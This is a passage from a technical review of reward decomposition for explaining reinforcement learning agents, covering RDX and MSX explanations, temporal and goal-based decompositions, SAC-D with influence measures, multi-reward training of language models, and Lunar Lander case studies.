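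Later work has largely kept these definitions. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) restates the RDX and both halves of the MSX for a group of agents that adjust codecs, the programs that compress video. Lin, Lam and Fern's *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) extends the MSX to agents that combine their separate predictions non-linearly instead of adding them.

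### Ties, empty explanations and close decisions

When several sets of advantages are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest sum and break any remaining ties by a fixed order of the component names. In the worst case, the number of equally good sets grows exponentially with the size of the MSX. For example, if there are ten advantages of 1 and a disadvantage of 4.5, any five advantages are enough to outweigh it, so there are 252 possible sets.

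Breaking a tie can leave out information that the user would want to know. In the barrel example, the total disadvantage is 2, so the crash advantage of +4 is enough by itself. Removing it from MSX⁺ gives v = 0, which either disadvantage exceeds. Progress and fuel are tied at −1. If the fixed order is alphabetical, the explanation will include fuel but not progress, and the reader won't learn that the swerve also slows the car down.

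If the preferred action is at least as good in every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both halves of the MSX as empty, and take this to mean that the agent expects the preferred action to be better in all respects. Taken literally, the second step would still require one advantage, because an empty set adds up to 0, which is not greater than a total disadvantage of 0. The definition also fails when v exactly equals d. With differences of +5, +1 and −5, MSX⁺ contains both advantages and v is 5, but no set of disadvantages adds up to more than 5. This will seldom happen with values from a neural network, which are rarely round numbers.

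In other cases the MSX is as long as the RDX. With differences of +3, +3 and −5, both advantages are needed to outweigh the disadvantage, so the explanation keeps all three bars. Close decisions are more likely to need many reasons, because the smaller advantages are then needed to outweigh the disadvantages.

The cut-off can also leave an important component out of the explanation. If the progress advantage of overtaking rose from 6 to 7.6, progress alone would outweigh the total disadvantage of 7.5. The explanation would then omit position, even though position would still favor overtaking by 4 points. Learned values always contain some error, so two agents with almost the same values can produce explanations of different lengths. The explanation also depends on how finely the designer divides the reward.

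### How many reasons the fruit collector needs

Erwig and colleagues introduced both kinds of explanation in their fruit-collecting problem, and their version of the MSX had only the positive half. The agent has 100 steps to reach the eight fruit locations, and lightning is more likely in some cells than in others.

In the example state, the agent moves right. The component values are enough to show why this is better than moving down, but they show less clearly why it is better than moving up. In the RDX comparing right with up, moving right has disadvantages in four reward types, which add up to 0.20. Its three largest advantages, all for fruit, add up to 0.22, so these three are a sufficient explanation. Explaining why right is better than left takes only one reason, because a single fruit gives moving right an advantage of 0.14, more than its total disadvantage of about 0.12.

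With nine reward types, an explanation could have zero to eight advantages. Erwig and colleagues counted the advantages for all pairs of actions under an optimal policy and found that one was enough to explain the preference in the vast majority of cases. They conclude that the technique is quite effective at directing a user's attention.

That is encouraging, but it comes from one small problem, and the count covers every pair of actions, including pairs where the answer is obvious. It also leaves out the negative half of the MSX, which Juozapaitis and colleagues added a year later. Whenever one advantage is enough, v is 0, so the full MSX also includes the largest disadvantage, if there is one, however small it is. Most of these explanations would then have two bars, still far fewer than nine.

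### An older and stricter test

Minimal sufficient explanations were in use before they were applied to reward decomposition. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) used them to explain recommendations from planning programs that already know the probabilities and rewards of their problem. One program advises students on which courses to take. Another prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, with explanations for the caregiver.

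A program can explain a recommended action by how often the agent should expect to receive each reward. For each value that a reward can take, the program calculates the expected number of times the agent will receive it, written λ. If the problem has a discount factor, later occasions count for less. Multiplying λ by the reward gives a term, and the terms add up to the value of the recommended action. The program then looks for the smallest set of terms that is enough to show that this action is better than every other. To test a set, it keeps the terms in the set at their real values and replaces the reward in every omitted term with the lowest possible one. The total must still be greater than the value of every other action.

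In the car and barrel example, the explanation must include the term for missing the barrel, even though it adds nothing to the value of swerving. Swerving hits the barrel 0.1 times on average and misses it 0.9 times, and the reward for a miss is 0. If the explanation leaves out the term for a miss, the program has to count those 0.9 misses as crashes at −10 each. This lowers the value of swerving from 5 to −4, which is less than the 3 for holding straight. The program would present the term in a set sentence, saying roughly that swerving is likely to avoid the barrel about 0.9 times, which is as high as for any other action.

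Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the pessimistic assumption because the agent's preference depends on the disadvantages it actually predicts. The MSX therefore uses those predictions and shows the user the most important ones. Erwig and colleagues also note that an explanation from Khan and colleagues has to prove the action better than all the others at once. Suppose swerving is better than holding straight because it avoids crashes, and better than braking because it makes more progress. The older method needs both reasons, while an MSX needs only the one relevant to the user's question.

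Both groups expect the older explanations to be longer, which seems right for a given problem, but Khan and colleagues' explanations were still short. In the course-advising problem, 134 starting states needed one term and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. In the handwashing problem, 382 random starting states needed between two and six terms out of 19. Explanations were again longer when the decision was close. In the course-advising problem, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81% as much when two were needed.

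The basic form of the older method relies on a separate component for every state, which would limit it to small problems. Erwig and colleagues describe the method as a whole this way, but Khan and colleagues also give a version for rewards that are the sum of several variables. This version has one term for each value of each variable, which makes it close to reward decomposition. They used it for a course-advising problem with 117.4 million states and needed only four terms.

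Khan and colleagues showed their explanations to 37 computer science students, who repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. The researchers extended the program to fill in the same terms for the student's choice, so that the student could compare the two.

### When the rewards arrive

Every bar in an RDX or MSX adds up rewards over the whole future, so it can't show when they will come. With γ = 0.9 and a 10-point crash penalty, a crash value of about −5 might mean an even chance of crashing now or a certain crash in seven steps, which would leave time to intervene.

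Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. The route down has four coins worth 1 each, and the route up ends at a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the expected rewards at each step are:

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
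| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.86 | −2.45 | +0.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. An RDX with coins and treasure as its components would have bars at +3.52 and −3.26, which could give the impression that the coins are worth more.

Temporal Reward Decomposition makes the network output a row of values for each action instead of a single total. The row has one entry for each of the next N rewards and a final entry for all later rewards combined. The entries add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can choose its actions as before.

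Training shifts the row along one place. Suppose the drone has just moved down and received no reward. From its new position, the best action has expected rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. Multiplying these by γ, moving each one step later and putting the reward just received at the front gives the target for moving down from the start, which is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. Rewards that move past the last separate entry go into the final one. As in drQ, the next action is the one with the highest total.

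The network has to learn each entry separately. When Towers and colleagues trained the network on only the sum, as in ordinary Q-learning, the entries didn't converge to the right values. Many different rows have the same sum, so a correct total doesn't determine when the rewards will arrive. In long games, each entry can cover several steps, which extends the forecast without adding outputs but makes the timing less exact. With two steps to an entry, the drone's row for moving down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81.

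Towers and colleagues applied the method to DQN agents that other researchers had trained on Atari games. For each agent, they trained a student, a new network with the longer output, first on a million stored steps and then on four million steps of its own play. An extra training term pushed the student towards the choices of its teacher, the original agent. With 25 separate entries, the students scored 399 to their teachers' 387 on Breakout, 1,444 to 1,324 on Space Invaders, and 2,756 to 2,433 on Ms. Pac-Man. These scores come from one random seed, so the small leads may be due to chance, but runs with other settings and three seeds also approached the teachers' scores. Training was about 10% slower than for ordinary DQN.

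The students' forecasts are often easy to interpret. DQN limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so in these games the expected reward at a given step, before discounting, is the probability of scoring then. In one state of Space Invaders, the forecast shows a high probability of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the probability of the third and fourth scores is spread over several steps. This fits the game, where the player can hit aliens only every so often and the distant future is harder to predict. However, the forecast explains the student, so as an explanation of the original agent it is only as accurate as the student's imitation.

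The method can also compare two actions. In one state of the submarine game Seaquest, the difference in expected reward between firing and doing nothing spikes once in each direction and then returns to zero. Firing now brings the reward slightly sooner than waiting does, probably because an agent that waits then fires on the next step or soon after. An RDX would add the two spikes, which nearly cancel, so it would show almost no difference.

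Towers and colleagues split the reward only by time, and leave also splitting it by kind to future work. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split it by both time and kind. For a trained policy, they learn to predict how much of each kind of reward it will collect within one step, two steps, and so on up to a limit. Subtracting each forecast from the next and removing the discount gives the expected reward at each step. They can forecast events in the same way, by counting 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, which gives its probability at each step.

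In one test, a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, in traffic that blocks one move in ten. In one state, the policy drives south. The forecast for this action shows that pickup is most likely at step 2 and drop-off at step 7, with a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. If the taxi drove east, it would refuel first, but the risk of running out is similar on both routes. Going south is better because the rewards come sooner and the trip is shorter.

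Ruggeri and colleagues checked the forecasts against exact probabilities and concluded that they are accurate for all actions. The average errors were tiny, but the drop-off probability was wrong by up to 0.12 for actions the policy would take and up to 0.44 for other actions. For those other actions, the probability of an ordinary move was wrong by up to 0.78. These larger errors matter when an explanation compares two actions, because the policy would usually reject one of them.

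*TalkToAgent* runs a simulation from the current state and records each reward component at every step, instead of learning the forecasts. It follows earlier work that simulated the most likely future after each action. Ruggeri and colleagues object that simulating only the most likely future can miss much of what may happen in an unpredictable environment. For example, if swerving hits the barrel one time in ten, the most likely future has no crash, so swerving would look safe.

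### Which goal the agent is pursuing

Component values also depend on where the agent is going, but an RDX doesn't show this. For example, an agent in the centre of an arena 12 metres square has to visit one place on the left and one on the right, in either order. There is an obstacle on the left. The agent moves a quarter of a metre at a time. Its reward has a navigation component, which penalises distance from the places it hasn't visited, and an obstacle component, which penalises getting close to the obstacle.

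When a drQ agent has learned this task, its values at the centre slightly favour a step east, and the obstacle component is close to zero for every move. These values don't show whether the agent will visit the place on the right or take one step east and then turn left towards the obstacle, in which case an observer might want to stop it. Changing the agent's input so that the place on the right counts as already visited makes the obstacle values noticeably larger. The agent hasn't moved, but it now has to go left. This is related to the problem of tied actions, where two equally good policies had different component values.

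Hierarchical reinforcement learning can make the current goal visible by splitting the agent into two controllers. The upper controller chooses one of 121 points in the arena as the next goal, and the lower controller has ten steps to reach it. The lower controller learns with drQ and receives the goal as part of its input, so its component values describe how it will behave while pursuing that goal. The observer sees the goal on the map alongside the RDX.

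Changing only the goal, while the agent stays in the same position, changes the explanation. If the obstacle lies between the agent and its goal, the best move is south, and the RDX shows that the reason is to keep away from the obstacle. If the goal is on the other side, the best move is east, and the obstacle does not affect the choice. The obstacle penalty for moving east is ten times as large with the first goal as with the second, even though the step ends in the same place, because the agent would have to come back past the obstacle to reach the first goal. This difference would look like an error to a reader who did not know the goal.

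Robots can get some of the same benefit from larger actions, each a meaningful step in the task. An explanation then compares whole steps, so the observer doesn't have to guess what a small movement is for.

Showing the goal requires an agent trained with a hierarchy, because one trained without it has no explicit goal to display. The designer also has to decide what counts as a goal and write a separate reward for the upper controller. In the arena, the goals are positions, so they show where the agent is heading but not why the upper controller chose that place. Explaining that choice would require a second set of component values for the upper controller's decisions.

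## Decomposition in actor-critic agents with continuous actions

The RDX and MSX compare actions from a short list, but the driver of a car can turn the wheel to any angle and press the pedal to any depth. Each action is one of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A drDQN agent finds its best action by calculating the total for every action, which is impossible here. An engineer who asks why the car swerved also has no fixed set of rejected actions to compare with the swerve.

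Actor-critic methods solve the first of these problems with two networks. The actor takes in a state and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. The critic takes in a state and an action and estimates the action value. Training adjusts the actor by following the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the estimated value fastest. If the estimated value rises as a car steers further left, training adjusts the actor to steer further left in that state.

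### A three-step recipe

MacGlashan and colleagues, a team at Sony AI, showed that many actor-critic algorithms need only three changes:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using that component's reward in place of the total reward.
3. Multiply each output by its component's weight, add up the results, and improve the actor on this sum.

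In symbols, the actor learns from Q(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s,a), where w_i is the weight of component i.

The actor supplies the next action in every update, so all the components assume the same later behaviour, which rules out HRA's fault. The values still include any randomness in the actor's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues trained actors that pick actions partly at random but had them take the average action in testing, so their component values have a mild form of drSARSA's problem with exploration.

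The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can change the weight on crashes during training without changing the quantity the crash output predicts. But the outputs estimate values under the current policy, so they don't show what those values would be after retraining with the new weight.

### From SAC to SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues applied reward decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and called the result SAC-D. SAC gives the agent a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, so that the actor doesn't settle on one way of acting too early. The bonus for action a in state s is −α log π(a|s), where α sets the bonus's weight. Less probable actions get a larger bonus.

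SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward component:

r_entropy = −γ α log π(a′|s′).

The bonus is multiplied by γ because it belongs to the next step. (The paper's algorithm omits the minus sign, but its target for ordinary SAC includes it.) An explanation of a SAC-D agent therefore needs a bar for the bonus, a reward that the designer never attached to any event in the task. Without that bar, the others won't add up to the total that trained the actor.

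SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counteract overestimation. The actor learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates, which are often too high. With a single critic, these inflated values would enter later targets and inflate other estimates.

With several components, there are two ways to take the lower estimate. Suppose the critics disagree about driving flat out:

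| | Progress | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Second critic | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Lower value in each component | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| All values from the critic with the lower total | 10 | −6 | 4 |

Taken literally, the recipe uses the lower value for each component, which gives a total of 2, although neither critic's own total is below 4. The problem grows with the number of components. Suppose there are nine, and each prediction is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of two predictions is then 0.5 too low on average, so the sum of nine is 4.5 too low on average. Taking all nine values from the critic with the lower total gives a sum that is only about 1.7 too low on average.

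SAC-D therefore takes all component predictions from whichever critic predicts the lower total. The actor exploits errors only in the total, so only the total needs a conservative estimate. Using one critic for all the components also keeps their values consistent.

### When components pull the network in different directions

As in a drDQN with shared layers, training one output of SAC-D's critic can change the others. The program calculates the gradient of each component's prediction error with respect to the shared weights, then takes a step that should reduce the errors. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting if they point away from each other, meaning their inner product is negative. The paper's hypothesis is that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the error surface curves sharply.

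For example, in a critic with two shared weights, a progress gradient of (1, 1) and a crash gradient of (−10, 2) average to (−4.5, 1.5). A small gradient-descent step using this average reduces each component's error in proportion to the inner product of the average and that component's gradient. The inner product is 48 for crash and −3 for progress, so the step improves the crash prediction and worsens the progress prediction.

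From all directions within a set distance of the average gradient, Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad) chooses the one that gives the worst-off component the largest improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues set this distance to half the length of the average gradient. In the example, CAGrad would choose about (−2.8, 3.2), which improves crash by 34.6 and progress by 0.35. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, training still converges to the optimum of the average error.

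MacGlashan and colleagues treated each reward component as a separate task for CAGrad. In the two environments they examined, CAGrad tended to give less weight to components with larger errors, which stopped those components from dominating the shared network.

### What decomposed training costs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested SAC-D on eight simulated environments, from a running cheetah with two reward components to a lunar lander with nine. They trained ten agents per algorithm in each environment, using settings that had already worked for SAC. They ran each agent's last ten saved policies for ten episodes each and scored them relative to SAC's average.

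The naive version, which takes the lower value for each component and doesn't use CAGrad, scored well below SAC overall. SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly above SAC, though its scores varied more. SAC-D without CAGrad matched SAC or scored slightly below it in most environments.

SAC-D did much worse than SAC in Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk. An episode of Ant can end early in failure, which removes all future rewards, but this happens so rarely that the agent has few examples to learn from. Suppose the critic predicts 60 for forward progress and −40 for the effort of moving, and the episode ends. The total is wrong by 20, a squared error of 400. The two components are wrong by 60 and 40, and their squared errors add up to 5,200. MacGlashan and colleagues found very large errors of this kind, and suggest that SAC is affected less because the components partly cancel. When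 they removed early endings, both algorithms improved and their scores were much closer. CAGrad also greatly improved SAC-D's results in the original version.

Another exception was Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. There, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly outscored SAC. Data collection and training ran on separate machines, so the two algorithms might have learned from different data. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one training step for each environment step, and SAC-D with CAGrad still scored higher after a million steps. Learning several predictions may help the network form better features, but MacGlashan and colleagues leave this question open.

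These comparisons are in training steps, not hours. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC took 174 steps a second, SAC-D took 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad took 26, because CAGrad solves a small optimization problem at every step. A million steps would take about 1.6 hours with SAC and 10.7 hours with CAGrad, though a faster solver might narrow the gap.

The benchmark is good evidence that an agent can learn component values without losing performance, at least with two to nine components and enough computing time. Other researchers can't easily check the results because MacGlashan and colleagues were unable to release their code or data.

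### Measuring a component's influence

An RDX is still possible with continuous actions because the critic can evaluate any action, but the user has to specify an alternative to compare with the agent's action. MacGlashan and colleagues propose a measure called influence that needs no alternative. A component's influence is how much the agent's decision would change if that component were removed.

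Taken literally, this means training one agent on the full reward and another on the reward without component i, then measuring the distance between their actions in state s:

I\*_i(s) = ‖ π\*(s) − π\*_¬i(s) ‖.

The symbol ¬i means "without component i". This would require a new agent for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. The first keeps the trained critic and drops component i from its sum, which leaves Q_¬i(s,a) = Σ_{j≠i} w_j Q_j(s,a). Influence is then the distance between the best actions under the two sums:

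‖ argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_¬i(s,a) ‖.

Finding the best of infinitely many actions is slow, and small errors in the critic can shift it a long way. The second approximation therefore replaces the best action with one small step of improvement from the actor's current action ā. With the full sum, this step leads to ā + λ∇Q(s,ā), where λ is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action. Without component i, it leads to ā + λ∇Q_¬i(s,ā). Subtracting one from the other removes ā and leaves

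I_i(s) = λ ‖ ∇Q(s,ā) − ∇Q_¬i(s,ā) ‖.

The two sums differ only by w_i Q_i, so the formula simplifies to

I_i(s) = λ ‖ w_i ∇Q_i(s,ā) ‖.

Influence is thus the steepness of the component's value around the chosen action, multiplied by the component's weight and the step size λ. Dividing it by the sum of all the components' influences gives the fractional influence, which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on λ.

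In an invented example, a car chooses a steering position x and a pedal position y, each between −1 and 1. Progress would be greatest at (0.8, 0.6), a sharp right turn with the pedal well down. The risk of a crash is lowest at (0, 0), straight ahead with the pedal released. The car also expects a bonus of 50 for finishing, whatever it does now. With all weights equal to 1, the component values are

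Q_progress = 10 − (x − 0.8)² − (y − 0.6)²,

Q_crash = −9(x² + y²),

Q_finish = 50.

If the actor currently chooses (0.4, 0.3), the results are:

| Component | Value | Gradient (steering, pedal) | Length of gradient | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9.75 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 10% |
| Crash | −2.25 | (−7.2, −5.4) | 9 | 90% |
| Finish | 50 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The finishing bonus makes up most of the total value of 57.5, but it has no influence on what the actor learns because the car receives the same bonus whichever action it takes. If the bonus varied slightly with the action, it would have a slight influence. The progress component pushes the actor towards a sharper turn and more speed, but the crash component pushes it nine times as hard in the opposite direction, so the actor will learn to turn less and slow down.

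MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate influence with a similar case, in which one component is large but almost flat and another has little influence because a third outweighs it. But their formula doesn't always show that a component has been outweighed. In the example, the best action for the total is (0.08, 0.06). Removing progress would move the best action by only 0.1, while removing crash would move it by 0.9, so crash still matters far more by the first approximation. However, the gradients at the best action are (1.44, 1.08) for progress and (−1.44, −1.08) for crash. These have equal lengths, so the formula gives each component a fractional influence of 50%.

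This happens because the components' gradients sum to zero at the peak of the total. Each gradient is therefore opposite to the sum of the others, so no component can have more than half of the fractional influence. A larger share means that the actor isn't at the critic's peak, or that the best action is at the limit of the agent's range, such as a fully pressed pedal. An engineer who reads a 50% share as "half the reason" for a decision could therefore be badly mistaken.

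Influence also has no sign, so it doesn't show in which direction a component would change the action. It depends on the units of the actions, since measuring the steering angle in degrees instead of radians makes the steering part of every gradient smaller. Its main practical advantage over the RDX is that it is easy to average over many states. MacGlashan and colleagues plot fractional influence during single episodes and over whole training runs to find faults in an agent's design.

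### Policies trained without action values

The influence formula needs a critic that evaluates actions, which many current systems don't have. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method for training robots in simulation, uses a critic that estimates only the state value V(s), the expected return from state s under the present policy. PPO tries an action and checks whether things turned out better than the critic expected. The difference is the advantage, which in its simplest form is

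A = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If the advantage is positive, PPO makes the action more likely in future.

Decomposition still works for state values, but it gives less information. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2025) uses it to improve training, giving PPO's critic one output for each reward component and calculating a separate advantage for each. When the gradients of two components conflict, the method protects task rewards, such as reaching a goal, from secondary ones, such as penalties for using too much torque. It scored 4.6% higher than PPO on average across 13 simulated robot tasks, with larger gains where the components conflicted more.

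Suppose the crash value is −3 as a car approaches a barrier and −0.5 after it swerves. With γ = 0.9 and no crash, the crash advantage of the swerve is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 3 = 2.55. The swerve therefore turned out better than the car's average behaviour in that state, but we can't tell from this what would have happened if the car had held straight. A single result may also be partly luck. If the critic is accurate, averaging the advantage over many tries of the same action gives Q_c(s,a) − V_c(s), and subtracting these averages for two actions gives an RDX. This requires the agent to have tried both actions often enough in similar states.

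*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains one state value for each objective, but gives the critic the designer's weights as an input. When the designer changes the weights, the critic can predict the reward that a policy adapted to the new weights would collect for each objective, which SAC-D can't do. Because the critic learns state values, it still doesn't compare individual actions.

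Separate outputs can also improve training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) applies PPO to image generators. Training with a critic that had a separate output for each of three image scores gave better results on all three than training with a critic that had one shared output. The poor results of naive SAC-D are therefore not a general consequence of predicting rewards separately.

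For language models, an action is choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of these models have a critic, but the critic doesn't always separate the rewards. *T1* (2026) uses a critic as large as the agent to train an agent that works in a computer terminal, and this critic outputs a single number. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic with two outputs, one for a primary goal such as a correct answer and one for a secondary goal such as a short answer, so every token in a response has two advantages.

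Yuan and colleagues don't simply add these advantages, because a strong secondary signal could then reverse the primary one. If the two have opposite signs, the combined advantage is

A = A_primary × [1 − tanh( α|A_secondary| / |A_primary| )],

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here α is the strength of the secondary goal, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With α = 1, a primary advantage of 1 and a secondary advantage of −2 combine to about 0.04, while their sum is −1. A bar chart that added the two would therefore suggest that training discouraged a token when it slightly favoured it. (A later rescaling can change the sign, but not the order of tokens that the primary goal favours and disfavours.)

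Group-relative methods do not use a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and calculates how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers with several rewards generally add them up before this calculation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes the scaling but still uses the total.

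Adding rewards before scaling them can hide important differences between responses. Suppose two responses are each rewarded on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first response fails both. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, whether the second passes one test or both. Liu and colleagues instead scale each reward separately, add the results, and then rescale the sums across the batch. Before that last step, the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41 if the second response passes both tests. The separate advantages show which tests a response did well on relative to the group, but every token in a response receives the same ones because they are computed for the finished response.

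*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spreads each reward's advantage unevenly over the tokens. The method runs the model over its own response twice, once with all the information used to check the rewards and once without the information for one reward. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive more of that reward's advantage. In one database query, the model named a table "telefone" that didn't exist, and the method put the penalties mainly on that name and on the selected columns. The method helps to locate an error by measuring how relevant each token is to a reward, but it doesn't predict how much reward would have followed a different token.

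These methods for training with several rewards therefore supply state values, advantages or scores for finished responses, but none supplies component values for actions the agent didn't take. An engineer can still estimate those after training, with learned forecasts like those of Ruggeri and colleagues or simulations like those in *TalkToAgent*. For a language model, one could sample many continuations after each of two possible next tokens, score every continuation on each reward, and subtract one token's average score from the other's for each reward. Training doesn't need this comparison, so the sampling would take extra computation.

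## What component values have revealed about trained agents

A reinforcement learning agent may fail because its inputs leave out something it needs, because one part of the reward overwhelms another, or because it never tries the actions that would have earned more reward. These failures can look the same from outside, and a developer who can't tell them apart has to change one part of the design, retrain and see whether the score improves. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend looking at the component values first to narrow down the cause.

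A chart of component values can only suggest the cause of a fault. To confirm it, the developer has to change the suspected cause and check that the fault goes away, and researchers have done this for only some of the published findings. They were also presenting their own methods and chose which cases to publish, so the cases show what a developer can find with component values, but not how often the charts mislead or turn up nothing useful.

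### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Two teams studied Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent has to bring a small spacecraft down on a landing pad. In the version that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the agent can fire the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none. They split the reward into eight components:

| Purpose | Components |
|---|---|
| Outcome | crash (−100), safe landing (+100) |
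| Fuel | main engine, side engines |
| Shaping | staying upright, leg contact with the ground, distance to the pad, speed |

Designers add shaping rewards to guide the agent and speed up learning. An untrained agent almost never lands by luck, so without this guidance it would rarely receive the landing bonus.

drDQN and drDSARSA both learned to land consistently. When Juozapaitis and colleagues inspected these agents, they were surprised to find that the shaping rewards governed almost all of the decisions. In a typical state near the pad, they expected the crash penalty to matter most. Instead, speed and distance to the pad dominated the MSX comparing the main engine with no engine. They consider this important for developers to know, because the hints are only a means to a safe landing.

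These agents may still have learned a lot about crashes. The MSX compares actions that differ for only one step, and a good pilot can usually recover from a single missed firing. The expected crash penalty is therefore almost the same either way, so the crash bar is short, whereas speed and distance change immediately. Researchers could test this directly by dropping the shaping components from the total and counting how often the best action changes, or by retraining with weaker shaping rewards, but Juozapaitis and colleagues report neither test.

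MacGlashan and colleagues reached a similar interpretation using a different measure. They trained ten SAC-D agents on a continuous-action version of Lunar Lander and plotted each component's average fractional influence, meaning its share of the total influence on the agent's next action, during training. The crash penalty's share was large at first and later shrank, which suggests that the agents first learned to avoid crashing. The landing bonus had little influence early on. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept large shares throughout, while several other components never had much influence. They suggest that the agents may rely too heavily on the shaping rewards, and that the weak components may be unnecessary or need more attention.

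Two teams using different algorithms found the same pattern, which makes it more credible. It is still unclear whether relying on hints does any harm, since both teams' agents landed well.

### Why the HRA lander crashed

HRA never learned to land. Its policy got steadily worse during training, and the lander either rose until it left the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. In one state before a crash, the agent preferred to leave the engines off. The RDX comparing this with firing the main engine showed advantages in fuel, speed and stability. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending the flight quickly to avoid further penalties. They blamed HRA's update, which optimizes each component separately.

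drDQN and drDSARSA succeeded with the same rewards as HRA and differ from it only in the next action they use for learning, which supports the paper's view that HRA's update was at fault. The same fault kept HRA against the wall in Cliffworld.

The evidence that the agent crashed to avoid penalties is weaker. HRA's fuel component is calculated as if the agent will never fire an engine again, so it includes no further fuel penalties however long the flight lasts. This explains why the agent doesn't fire now, but not why it would end the flight. The speed bar is also doubtful, because Juozapaitis and colleagues found serious errors in the same agent's speed values.

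### Penalties with positive values

A reward component that only subtracts points can't have a positive true value, so a developer can recognize a positive estimate as an error without knowing the correct number. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive estimates for penalties in the HRA agent, including the speed penalty. They doubt that anyone would have noticed these errors without separate component values, since an ordinary agent's total value can be positive or negative.

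They traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, and to bootstrapping, which means learning one estimate from another. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even small gradients can produce full-sized steps. Early in training, this pushed some penalty values slightly above zero, and bootstrapping then used those values to compute later targets. For example, if the agent receives no penalty now and the next state's value is wrongly +1, the target is 0.99.

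An error like this would gradually fade in a table, but in a network, raising one state's value can also raise the next state's value, so the error can grow. HRA adds to the problem because it uses each component's own highest next value, which favours estimates that are too high.

Juozapaitis and colleagues don't report training with a different optimizer, so they didn't confirm Adam's role experimentally. Speed is also an uncertain example. MacGlashan and colleagues list only the crash penalty and the two fuel costs as Lunar Lander components that can never be positive. The standard simulator bases the speed hint on the change in speed, so a lander that slows down earns points.

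MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in SAC-D. After the agent had learned to land, its crash values tended to drift above and below zero. They capped the training target at zero,

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′,a′)),

and added a training penalty for any positive crash prediction. The predictions then stayed negative, but the agents landed no better than before.

This fix makes the values easier to interpret, but it doesn't test what caused the error, because the constraints push positive values down whatever their cause. They also don't correct values that have the right sign but the wrong size, such as a crash value of −5 that should be −0.5.

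The error may stem from the size of the agent's memory. It was most pronounced when the memory held 20,000 steps instead of the usual million, and MacGlashan and colleagues used this smaller memory for their published comparison. Once an agent lands reliably, a small memory soon contains few crashes, which may leave the network with too few examples of the penalty for crashing.

### A missing input after touchdown

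MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the lander's predictions with the rewards it later collected. Every component's prediction flattened near the end of an episode. This was correct for most components, but the landing value should have kept rising as the bonus approached. They found that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus. Nothing in the agent's input changes during the wait, so the network has to make the same prediction at every step.

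With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 is worth about 79 when it is 24 steps away and 100 when it arrives. Even the best single prediction for those 25 steps would typically be off by about 6 points.

MacGlashan and colleagues added an input for the time since the lander stopped moving. It counts the steps since every velocity fell below 0.001 and divides them by 40. To test it, they recorded 2,000 flights by an agent trained without this input. They then trained two new networks to predict the landing reward from these recordings, one with the input and one without. They checked both on the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings:

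| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new input | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With the new input | 1.05 | 0.996 |

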